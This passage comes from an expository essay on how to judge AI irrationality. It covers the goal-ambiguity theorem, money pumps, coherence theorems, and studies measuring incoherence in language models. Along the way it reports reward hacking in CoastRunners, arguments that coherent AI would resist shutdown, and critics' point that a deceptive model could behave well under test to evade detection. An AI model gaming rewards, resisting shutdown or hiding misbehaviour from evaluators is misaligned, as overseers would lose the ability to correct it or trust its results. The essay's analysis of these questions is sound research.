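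A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the agent's behaviour π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely and knows how the world responds to each action, so she can learn nothing more by watching and only has to find the right p and R.

The paper's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. For example, a man who walks to the bakery every morning might want to avoid bread, if his planning is faulty enough to take him there anyway.

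Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the agent's preferences stay in the same order. Behaviour in one environment may also fit several goals, but if the agent acts optimally, an observer can narrow them down by watching it in other environments. Watching more environments does not help when the agent's reasoning is also unknown, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent does everywhere.

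### Three readings of the same purchases

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy. To see how they work, suppose the program only ever buys paper and pens.

Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to every alternative. The greedy planner, p_g, picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Under R_π, that is always the action the agent takes, so p_g(R_π) = π. On this reading, the program wants expensive paper and cheap pens, and it never makes a mistake.

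We can also reverse both parts. The reward function −R_π gives −1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to every alternative, and the planner −p_g picks the action with the lowest reward. The two reversals cancel out, so the policy is again π. On this reading, the program's goals count against everything it buys, and its planner always picks the worst option by those goals.

The remaining pair has a reward function that gives 0 to everything and a planner, p_π, that returns π for any reward function. Under this pair, the program has no preferences, and the planner alone determines what it buys.

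| Option | Does the program buy it? | Always gets what it wants (picks the highest) | Always gets what it hates (picks the lowest) | Wants nothing (ignores the numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper at £4 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper at £6 | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pens at £3 | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pens at £5 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary reading is that the program wants the cheaper item and makes a mistake when buying paper. This also fits the purchases, but no better than the other readings do. The same two purchases are therefore consistent with perfect rationality, complete self-defeat, one mistake in two, or the program having no goal that it could fail to achieve.

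### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the facts equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They show that for every pair (p, R) compatible with the agent's behaviour,

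K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. The reason is that anyone who has a program for p and R can apply p to R, which gives π, and then needs only a few more lines to turn π into the planner p_π and add an empty goal. The same argument works for the other two degenerate pairs, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than they are.

The shortest program that reproduces an agent's behaviour may well contain a list of goals and a routine that works out how to achieve them. But we can still interpret the agent as wanting nothing if we call that whole program the planner and set the goal to zero. Simplicity can be a reason to prefer one program over another, but it does not determine which part of the program is the goal.

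The proof also covers a non-degenerate pair. If (p, R) is the correct account of an agent, then (−p, −R), which attributes the opposite goals to the agent, fits the same behaviour and is about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their example is anchoring, in which thinking of an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of one's social security number, changes how much one will pay for something. An account that treats this as a bias has to specify how large it is for each person and each product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so a sensible account contains many choices that the behaviour does not determine. They offer this argument as a conjecture,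 with mostly qualitative support. The observer's difficulty doesn't depend on it, since a tie between the correct account and its opposite is enough to create the difficulty.

The length of a description depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account of a given person is the single character "0" and every other account is enormously long. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying a planner to a reward function take only a few lines. An opponent who rejected that limit would have to justify her own language, and a language that favours human ideas of rationality already contains the assumption she needs.

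Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the measure of simplicity also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would admit mixtures of them, such as an agent that wants nothing in half of its situations and wants to do exactly what it does in the other half.

A physicist could use the same trick, folding the starting positions of the planets into the laws of motion, and still predict the same eclipses. But the ambiguity matters a great deal for a machine that is supposed to help someone, because a goal and its opposite call for opposite help. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function compatible with all its observations under which its performance falls short of the best possible by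 at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Interpretationists can partly answer this problem by requiring, as Lederman and Mahowald do, that attributing beliefs and desires make predictions easy to derive. The reading on which the program wants nothing fails this test, because one must already know what the program will buy to specify its planner. But the reversed account passes nearly as well as the correct one. If a chess program tries to win and plays well, an observer can also predict its moves by supposing that it tries to lose and always picks the move that serves this aim worst. Nobody takes the second description seriously, because we assume that agents tend to get what they want. That assumption is a form of charity that we bring to the program's moves rather than learn from them.

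### What training and internals can add

People often judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Lewis makes such an assumption when he requires that Karl and his interpreters share basic values. These assumptions are riskier to make about a machine that has no human upbringing, but its developers know things about it that nobody knows about Karl.

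For example, an AI system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. Someone who saw only the boat would think that it raced badly, but someone who also knew that the training rewarded points would see that the system was good at collecting them and that its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) similarly argue in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that much of the apparent irrationality of language models arises because critics judge them by measures that differ from their training goals.

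Still, a training goal is only evidence of what the trained system pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly point out that explaining human biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced assumes that our goals are roughly those of evolution, "which is certainly not the case". A system trained to collect points might likewise have learned to seek something that coincided with points during training, and the difference would show only in a new game.

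Knowledge of the software helps more directly with the planner. If a language model gives a wrong answer one time in twenty, but never when the software always picks the most probable token, an engineer can attribute the wrong answers to random sampling. She can test this because sampling is a separate piece of code that she can switch off. The network has no comparable labelled part for its goals.

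In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Only two tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both accounts. If we could read her algorithm with labels, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half.

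That would settle the matter if the part labelled "chance of winning" really does represent the chance of winning. But the parts of a brain or a neural network don't come labelled, so an observer has to interpret them, much as Quine's linguist has to interpret "Gavagai". In the comments on a later post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of someone's brain would help without a function that derives the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Internal evidence can therefore rule out many accounts that behaviour leaves open, but only if the observer already has some rule for recognising a goal.

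Another approach is to ask people what they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents human feedback on a system's behaviour as an alternative to inferring goals from what people do, partly because rewards are hard to identify from demonstrations. But giving a rating is also behaviour, and a tired rater may choose the longer of two answers without reading either, so the developer still needs an assumption about how ratings relate to what raters want.

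### Three hotels

A critic might therefore ask only whether an agent's preferences fit together, without trying to discover its goals. The philosopher John Broome describes this position in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A Humean, or follower of David Hume, holds that no preference is irrational in itself, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's little finger. A moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational to hold together. This seems to let the critic find fault without deciding what anyone should want.

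Suppose a program that books hotels prefers the Abbey to the Bristol, the Bristol to the Crown, and the Crown to the Abbey. It has a room at the Abbey and £10 to spend on changes, and it will pay £1 to switch to a hotel it prefers. A travel agent offers it the Crown, then the Bristol, then the Abbey, each for £1, and it accepts every time. The program is now back at the Abbey with £7. If the offers continue, it will be there with £1 after nine changes in total.

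Philosophers call such an agent a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a professor who pays his dean $20 for each of three changes of contract and ends up with his original contract, $60 poorer. Gustafsson points out that this version is not very convincing, because an agent that knows all the offers in advance can look ahead. The booking program would predict that moving to the Bristol leads to paying again for the Abbey, so it would stop at the Crown if it prefers the Crown to an Abbey room that costs extra.

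Gustafsson therefore describes a better scheme. The travel agent first offers to leave the program alone for £1. If it refuses, he will offer the Bristol for free, and if it refuses that too, the Crown for free. The program can work backwards from the last offer. It would take the Crown over the Abbey, so when he offers the Bristol, it is really choosing between the Bristol and the Crown, and it would take the Bristol. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between paying £1 to keep the Abbey and ending up at the Bristol, so it pays. It could have kept the Abbey for free by refusing all three offers.

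The argument applies even if no one ever makes these offers. Gustafsson holds that whether an agent is rational should not depend on which situations it happens to meet. The argument does assume that the Abbey is the same outcome at the beginning and at the end.

### Which differences between outcomes count

Suppose the program distinguishes between staying at the Abbey having turned down the Bristol and staying there having turned down the Crown. From best to worst, its preferences are then:

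Abbey rather than Bristol, Bristol, Crown, Abbey rather than Crown

In the first scheme, the program pays £3 and finishes with its favourite outcome. If it had refused the first offer, it would have ended up with its least favourite. The travel agent still has the money, but we can no longer say that the program paid to get back to where it started.

Sometimes this kind of redescription is appropriate. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. For him, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is worse than staying at home after turning down Rome, so his preferences make sense.

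Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, contrasts Maurice with Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. Herb wants only the highest return, but he likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault and hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If Maurice may count staying at home as two outcomes, Herb may count buying Fiat as two outcomes. Splitting outcomes like this can remove any circle of preferences, so the rule against circles forbids nothing unless the splitting is limited.

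Under Broome's limit, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the mere presence of Volkswagen on the list is not. Gustafsson uses a similar rule and argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept the same thing for free. However, applying such a rule means declaring some preferences irrational in themselves, which the moderate Humean hoped to avoid.

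Filipović objects that the rule is hard to apply. He imagines Maurice at home watching a documentary about mountains and feeling silly because he refused to climb one. To decide whether this feeling separates two outcomes, we must know whether it makes one of them worse, which requires having already decided whether Maurice may reasonably care about it. And if feeling silly counts, it is not obvious why Herb's hatred of Fiat should be excluded. Filipović suggests keeping the coarse descriptions and accepting that the ban on circular preferences applies only in some domains.

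Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends the moderate Humean. In his view, decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and a separate theory has to explain where that description comes from. He discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a guest who would choose a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but who politely takes the small apple when the only alternative is the large one. An observer who recorded only the fruit would find the guest's preferences circular, because the record would leave out the guest's politeness.

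A critic can use Mamou's point if the difference that supposedly matters to the agent also affects its other choices. If Maurice wants to avoid cowardice, he should also find it hard to stay at home when a friend suggests a parachute jump. If he stays at home without a second thought, his explanation is doubtful. Herb's explanation predicts nothing about any choice except the ones it was meant to excuse. But this test assumes that people's concerns carry over from one situation to the next. Without that assumption, the reward function R_π can always explain the behaviour, since it treats every action in every situation as a separate outcome and gives the maximum reward to whatever the agent does.

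### Are there coherence theorems?

Money pumps are important in arguments about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a large family of "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent either behaves as if it maximises expected utility or adopts a dominated strategy. Expected utility is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. Since a very capable AI would presumably avoid dominated strategies, some writers conclude that it would maximise expected utility and would therefore be likely to seek resources and resist being switched off.

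In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replied that no theorem proves the first step. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, and implies nothing about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its options. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but they rest on assumptions that one can reject.

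Thornley focuses on the axiom of completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose you cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with this gap may trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. It has then lost a dollar without ever choosing something it likes less than what it gave up.

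The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album. Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows the offers in advance, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The booking program's preferences are not transitive, so the proof does not cover it. Gustafsson's argument for completeness assumes that only the options still ahead should affect a choice, but Thornley sees no reason to expect an advanced AI to follow that principle when ignoring it prevents losses.

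An observer could easily mistake such an agent for an incoherent one. It might agree to trade the album for the egg on Monday but refuse the same trade on Tuesday, because by then it had already given up the egg and a dollar. A record of only its final choices would leave out the earlier offers that explain the difference.

One of the first people to comment on Thornley's post called its title plainly wrong. The commenter argued that the theorems are real and concern a certain kind of coherence, and that denying they exist because their assumptions do not always hold is like denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting for the same reason. The commenter also found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system that lacks it without seeming foolish. Another objection was that few of the writers Thornley quotes believe that every advanced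 AI must fit expected utility exactly, since a system could violate an axiom in a tiny way that never matters.

Thornley answered that he was using earlier writers' definition of a coherence theorem. He was also disputing a weaker claim than the last objection supposes, namely that every agent that does not fit expected utility would adopt a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He seems right that none of the theorems on his list implies even this claim, though the commenter is also right that the theorems are relevant to coherence in a looser sense. The challenge to describe a useful system with incomplete preferences is fair, and the proof about the album does not meet it.

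The dispute leaves room for more modest claims about AI. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards such behaviour rather than a guarantee of it. This claim depends on how often systems face situations in which incoherence makes them lose something. Gustafsson could ignore that frequency because he was asking what rationality requires. Thornley's argument implies that an AI system's lack of a settled preference between two options does not by itself prove a defect. A critic would also have to show that the system loses something by it.

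### Putting the charge to the test

A critic who calls the £6 paper irrational must first say what she means by the word. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found no single definition of a rational agent in AI research. "Rational" can mean choosing what a human would choose, getting the best result, or getting a good result quickly. They also point out that systems in training often take random actions to explore. One such action may look foolish, even though a policy of exploring earns more reward in the long run.

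Suppose she means that the program fails to achieve its own goal with the information it has. As with the date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, she has to state the goal and the information. She needs evidence for the goal other than the disputed purchase, such as the office's instructions to keep costs down. She also has to say which differences between the two packs of paper count. If the £6 shop delivers the next day and the £4 shop takes a week, the program may distinguish between packs that she considers the same. She must also assume that the program is at least fairly good at getting what it wants. Otherwise, someone could suggest that it wants to waste money and keeps failing, and no purchase could refute that.

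Once she has stated all this, the office can test her charge. She might claim that the program received both prices, aims to pay the lower one, ignores delivery times, and goes wrong because it always picks the first shop on the list. If she is right, the program will buy the £4 pack when the office puts the £4 shop first. If it still pays £6, but switches as soon as the £4 shop offers next-day delivery, it was probably paying for faster delivery, and her charge fails.

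## How incoherence is measured, and what the measures assume

The critic who called the £6 paper irrational could test her charge because she had named a goal and could change the order of the shops. Researchers who study language models often want a more general score for incoherence that lets them compare models, and they have devised several. One compares a model's repeated attempts at the same task. Others check whether its stated probabilities obey the rules of probability, and a recent one measures how well a single degree of belief predicts its answers to many different questions. A model can do well on one score and badly on another.

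### Two ways to get a date wrong

Suppose one model always answers that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930, so it is two years out every time. Another answers 1931 half the time and 1933 the other half. Its average answer is 1932, which is right, although none of its individual answers is. Statisticians say that the first model's error is all bias and the second model's is all variance. Both are squared quantities, so that together they make up the average squared error:

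error = bias² + variance

The model that always answers 1930 has an error of 4 + 0 = 4, and the model that alternates has an error of 0 + 1 = 1.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this formula to ask how AI systems will fail as they become more capable. Many researchers worry about a system that competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and such a system should fail in much the same way each time. But a system might also be a "hot mess", whose failures serve no goal at all and differ from one attempt to the next. To tell these apart, the team defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a test:

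error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The model that always answers 1930 scores 0. The one that alternates scores 1, the worst possible score, even though each of its answers is closer to the truth.

The score also depends on what the evaluator counts as the right answer. Suppose the task was to write a quiz with a deliberate mistake, and the evaluator wanted the date 1930. The model that always gives 1930 makes no error, so it has no score. The other model's answers are the same as before, but their average is now two years from the target. Its error is 4 + 1 = 5, and its error-incoherence falls from 1 to 0.2.

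Hägele and colleagues accept that bias only makes sense relative to a target. They also point out that a model can be biased because it departs from its training objective, or because that objective departs from what the developers wanted. The boat that went in circles in CoastRunners is an example of the second.

### What the team tested

In the summer of 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the openly available Qwen3 models. All of these are now well behind the best models.

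The researchers chose tasks with clear targets. GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, where the target is the correct option. In SWE-bench, the model fixes bugs in real software, and the target is a program that passes every automated test. The researchers also asked about topics such as self-preservation and whether the model would accept changes to its training goals. Here, the target was the answer the evaluators considered safe, which depends more obviously on their judgment than the answer to a chemistry question does.

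The team usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of example questions before the real one and took three answers with each set. Part of the variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt, and counting it as incoherence assumes that the examples should not affect the answer. The commercial models could express uncertainty by giving each option a probability instead of choosing one. For these probabilities, the team used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure, in place of squared distances, but squared distances gave similar results.

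Some of the safety questions were open-ended. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one of these, about disconnection, differently on nearly every attempt. The team had another model convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far apart the lists were. This method measures variance but not bias, because there is no target answer. It also assumes that the lists differ only when the answers differ in some way that matters.

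The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had higher error-incoherence than those with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate. However, when the team used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

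The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models did better on questions of every difficulty, but their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

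### Nine times the score with a tenth of the error

Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it does not tell us how often or how badly a model fails. Consider an older and a newer model with these results:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Newer | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.9 |

The newer model has a tenth of the older model's error, and its answers vary slightly less. Its error-incoherence is nine times higher only because its bias has almost disappeared. A reader who treated the last column as a measure of reliability would choose the older, less accurate model.

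The ratio helps developers decide how to reduce the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging nine attempts by the newer model in the table would reduce its variance from 0.009 to 0.001 and its total error from 0.010 to 0.002. It would reduce the older model's error only from 0.10 to about 0.091, so that model's developers would need to find out why it keeps making the same mistake. Averaging also helps little once a model acts in the world, because an action such as sending an email cannot be undone and replaced with an average of several attempts.

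### What critics objected to

The team at first called their measure simply "incoherence", and critics complained that the name suggested far more than the team had measured. The researchers agreed that a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question would be perfectly coherent by this measure. One of them explained that they had studied only whether errors are consistent across attempts, not how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single transcript agree. They revised the paper and the accompanying blog post to use narrower terms.

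Critics also thought the paper gave too much weight to results in which larger models were more incoherent, since in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. A researcher on the team replied that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, and that two of the three main settings showed a clear rise. But one of those two is the experiment with small networks, and the other is an opinion survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither setting measures the errors of a language model that anyone uses. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which is a fair description.

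The result on reasoning length is much stronger as a correlation than as a causal claim. One critic suggested that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, whoever is arguing. If so, even comparing attempts at the same question would measure a property of the question rather than of the model. Alternatively, the model may lose track of its instructions as the text gets longer. A researcher could test this by repeating the instructions just before the step that went wrong and seeing whether the errors disappear.

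Some variation is not a fault. The best strategy against a skilled rock-paper-scissors player is to choose at random, and a user who asks for ten poems does not want the same poem ten times. A measure that allows only one correct move or poem would count this variation as error.

Most of the dispute was about what the results imply for safety. Hägele and colleagues think they are some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Critics replied that a deceptive system could give the desired answers whenever anyone tested it. A researcher on the team answered that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something its developers did not want. This is true if the evaluator measures what the system does when it acts on its own goal. But if the system behaves well during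 a test to avoid detection, its deception adds nothing to the measured bias, and its remaining errors could all be variance. The results therefore describe the errors models made on these tasks, and extending them to a system with a reason to hide its errors requires a further argument.

### Probabilities that should add up

Researchers can find some kinds of incoherence without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model states that a randomly chosen day in England has a 60 per cent chance of being rainy, a 50 per cent chance of being cold, and a 30 per cent chance of being both. The chance that it is rainy or cold must then be 80 per cent, because adding 60 and 50 counts the days that are both rainy and cold twice. In general, for any events A and B:

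P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In this case, 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0. If the model instead gave 70 per cent for "rainy or cold", the result would be 0.1. At least one of its four probabilities must then be wrong, though the test does not show which. Someone who bet at these odds could lose money whatever the weather, much as the hotel program lost money to the travel agent.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave tests of this kind to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics and society, such as whether Britain and Greece would have left the European Union by 2025. They asked for each probability separately and repeated the questions to see how much the answers varied. The models often broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people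 do. Larger models broke them less, but none was fully coherent.

The sum above is one of the easier tests to pass. A model that answered 50 per cent to every question would get 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, a perfect result. Zhu and Griffiths therefore also used sums with more positive terms than negative ones, such as:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

Here, the model that always answers 50 per cent gets 0.5. People and language models both did worse on sums that are unbalanced in this way.

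Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models might give such answers even if the probabilities behind them are coherent. On their account, which psychologists first developed for people, someone judging a probability draws on a small number of examples and then, because there are so few, moves the estimate towards the middle. If the underlying probability is θ, the number of examples is N, and β measures the pull towards the middle, the average stated probability is:

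(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With eight examples and β = 1, this comes to 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.6 for rainy, 0.2 for cold but not rainy, and 0.8 for rainy or cold, which are coherent because 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The stated probabilities would average 0.58, 0.26 and 0.74, and 0.58 + 0.26 − 0.74 is 0.1 instead of 0. The same distortion cancels out in the sum with two positive and two negative terms. A rival account, in which random noise corrupts the examples, predicts a similar pattern, and the models' answers did not clearly support one account over the other. Still, if something like this is right, a model with coherent beliefs can fail the test because of how it turns a belief into a number.

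An evaluator who uses these tests must also assume that the model understands the questions as she does. In everyday English, "rainy or cold" can mean one but not both. On that reading, the correct answer in our example is 50 per cent, because out of a hundred days, 30 are rainy but not cold and 20 are cold but not rainy. The sum would then be 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is a large violation even though the model made no mistake. Davidson's interpreter would consider translating "or" differently before deciding that the speaker could not reason. An evaluator can check for a similar misunderstanding by writing "rainy, cold or both" and seeing whether the violation disappears.

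### How newer models do

Results for later models are mixed, partly because the tests differ. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) concluded that the models of that time could not represent probabilistic beliefs coherently. Other researchers have tested whether models change their probabilities in response to evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models follow the theorem more closely. But *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) still found inconsistencies among the probabilities models give.

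The best recent models do well on at least one demanding test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether models' probabilities follow the law of total probability. Suppose a model puts the chance that a parcel went by road at 60 per cent and by air at 40 per cent. If it also puts the chance of arriving late at 50 per cent for road parcels and 10 per cent for air parcels, it should give this parcel a 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34 per cent chance of being late. Potash gave each of seven models 1,590 prompts containing records from which it had to infer the hidden cause.

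Potash measured the gap between the two sides of the equation in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models. Near a probability of 50%, these gaps amount to about two and three percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings, which helps separate a lasting inconsistency from the effect of a particular phrase. Because he had built the problems, he knew the correct probabilities and could measure coherence and accuracy separately.

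Longer reasoning was not associated with more or less coherence in Potash's test. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. This is compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error varies between attempts, while Potash measured whether a model's probabilities for related questions were consistent.

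It also matters whether the questions come in the same conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models often break basic rules of probability when the questions come in separate conversations. For example, the probabilities they give to all the possible outcomes may not add up to 100 per cent. The stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue, where a model that has already stated the chances of rain, cold and both can work out the chance of rain or cold by arithmetic. So an evaluator who wants to judge the network should ask in separate conversations, and one who wants to judge a single conversation should ask within it.

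Developers often check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the claims it calls 70 per cent likely turn out to be true. Matta, Naphade and Zou argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model can pass this check even if its probabilities are inconsistent with one another. In tests using their benchmark, also described in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31 per cent of the time. Common methods of improving calibration did not reduce such violations.

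### One belief behind sixteen answers

People break the rules of probability too, and we still explain much of what they do by their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore asked a question closer to interpretationism, which is whether a single number helps predict a model's answers to many different questions about some matter. It should if the model has a degree of belief about that matter and the number measures it.

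They tested nine models in three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, such as that of a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or history of heart disease, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to the enemy side, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two versions of a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

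Each domain had 500 cases, and Smolin and Wilder asked each model for 16 outputs about every case. For the patient, the model gives a probability of kidney disease as a number, picks a range that contains it, and picks a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 outputs are decisions. In one, the model decides whether to screen him. For the remaining twelve, Smolin and Wilder present four decisions in three ways each. In one version of a decision, they ask the model to screen the patient if his chance of disease is at least a third. In another, they ask it to treat missing a case as twice as bad as screening a healthy person. In the third, they offer a bet that wins two points if he has the disease and loses one if he does not. Someone who wants the best average result should answer "yes" to all three when the probability is above one third.

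Smolin and Wilder then treat the model's degree of belief as a latent variable, a quantity they cannot observe but can infer from its outputs. They call it z and let it range from 0 to 1. The probability that the model answers yes to a particular decision is given by:

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z

Each kind of decision has its own α and β. Together they set the cut-off, which is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. β also determines how sharply the model's answers change around that point. When the model states a probability as a number, that number is assumed to equal z on average, with some random variation.

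The researchers estimate α and β from one set of cases and test them on cases they held back. For a new patient, they might infer z from the three answers about probability and use it to predict all 13 decisions, or do the reverse. If the model's answers are only weakly related, no value of z will predict them well.

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases with different outcomes and checking how often the predictions put them in the right order. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. For the most capable models, the predictions got roughly 80 to 95 per cent right and explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. Asking the best models for a probability worked well, since that answer alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power above chance that all the other answers gave together.

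Smolin and Wilder also made the test harder by predicting decisions in a domain, or in a form such as bets, that they had not used to estimate the formula. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, but those for weaker models got considerably worse. This makes it less likely that the good scores came only from fitting a separate pattern to each kind of question.

### When answers clash on the surface

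Suppose a model gives a patient a 40 per cent chance of kidney disease. It agrees to screen him when the threshold for screening is one third, but rejects a bet that wins two points if he has the disease and loses one if he doesn't. The bet also breaks even at one third, so the two answers clash. Yet an observer may be able to predict both from the same belief.

Suppose the model's cut-off really is one third when the question states a threshold but one half when the question is about a bet, and β is 10 in both cases. If z is 0.4 for one patient, the formula gives about a 95 per cent chance that the model agrees to screen the patient and about a 2 per cent chance that it accepts the bet. If z is 0.7 for another patient, the model will almost certainly say yes to both. For each patient, both answers depend on the same belief, but the model applies a stricter cut-off to bets.

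Smolin and Wilder found patterns of this kind in weaker models, which often required a higher probability to accept a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose cut-offs were also closest to those in the instructions. The researchers do not call a stricter cut-off for bets irrational, since the model could be averse to risk. But a stricter cut-off does break the rule that a choice should stay the same when only its description changes, so a model can meet Smolin and Wilder's standard of coherence and still fail this one.

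Their method builds on *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026), which also points out that someone can sincerely hold beliefs that do not form a consistent set of probabilities. A model could be wrong about every patient and still score well, as long as it was wrong in the same direction in all 16 answers.

### What the formula takes for granted

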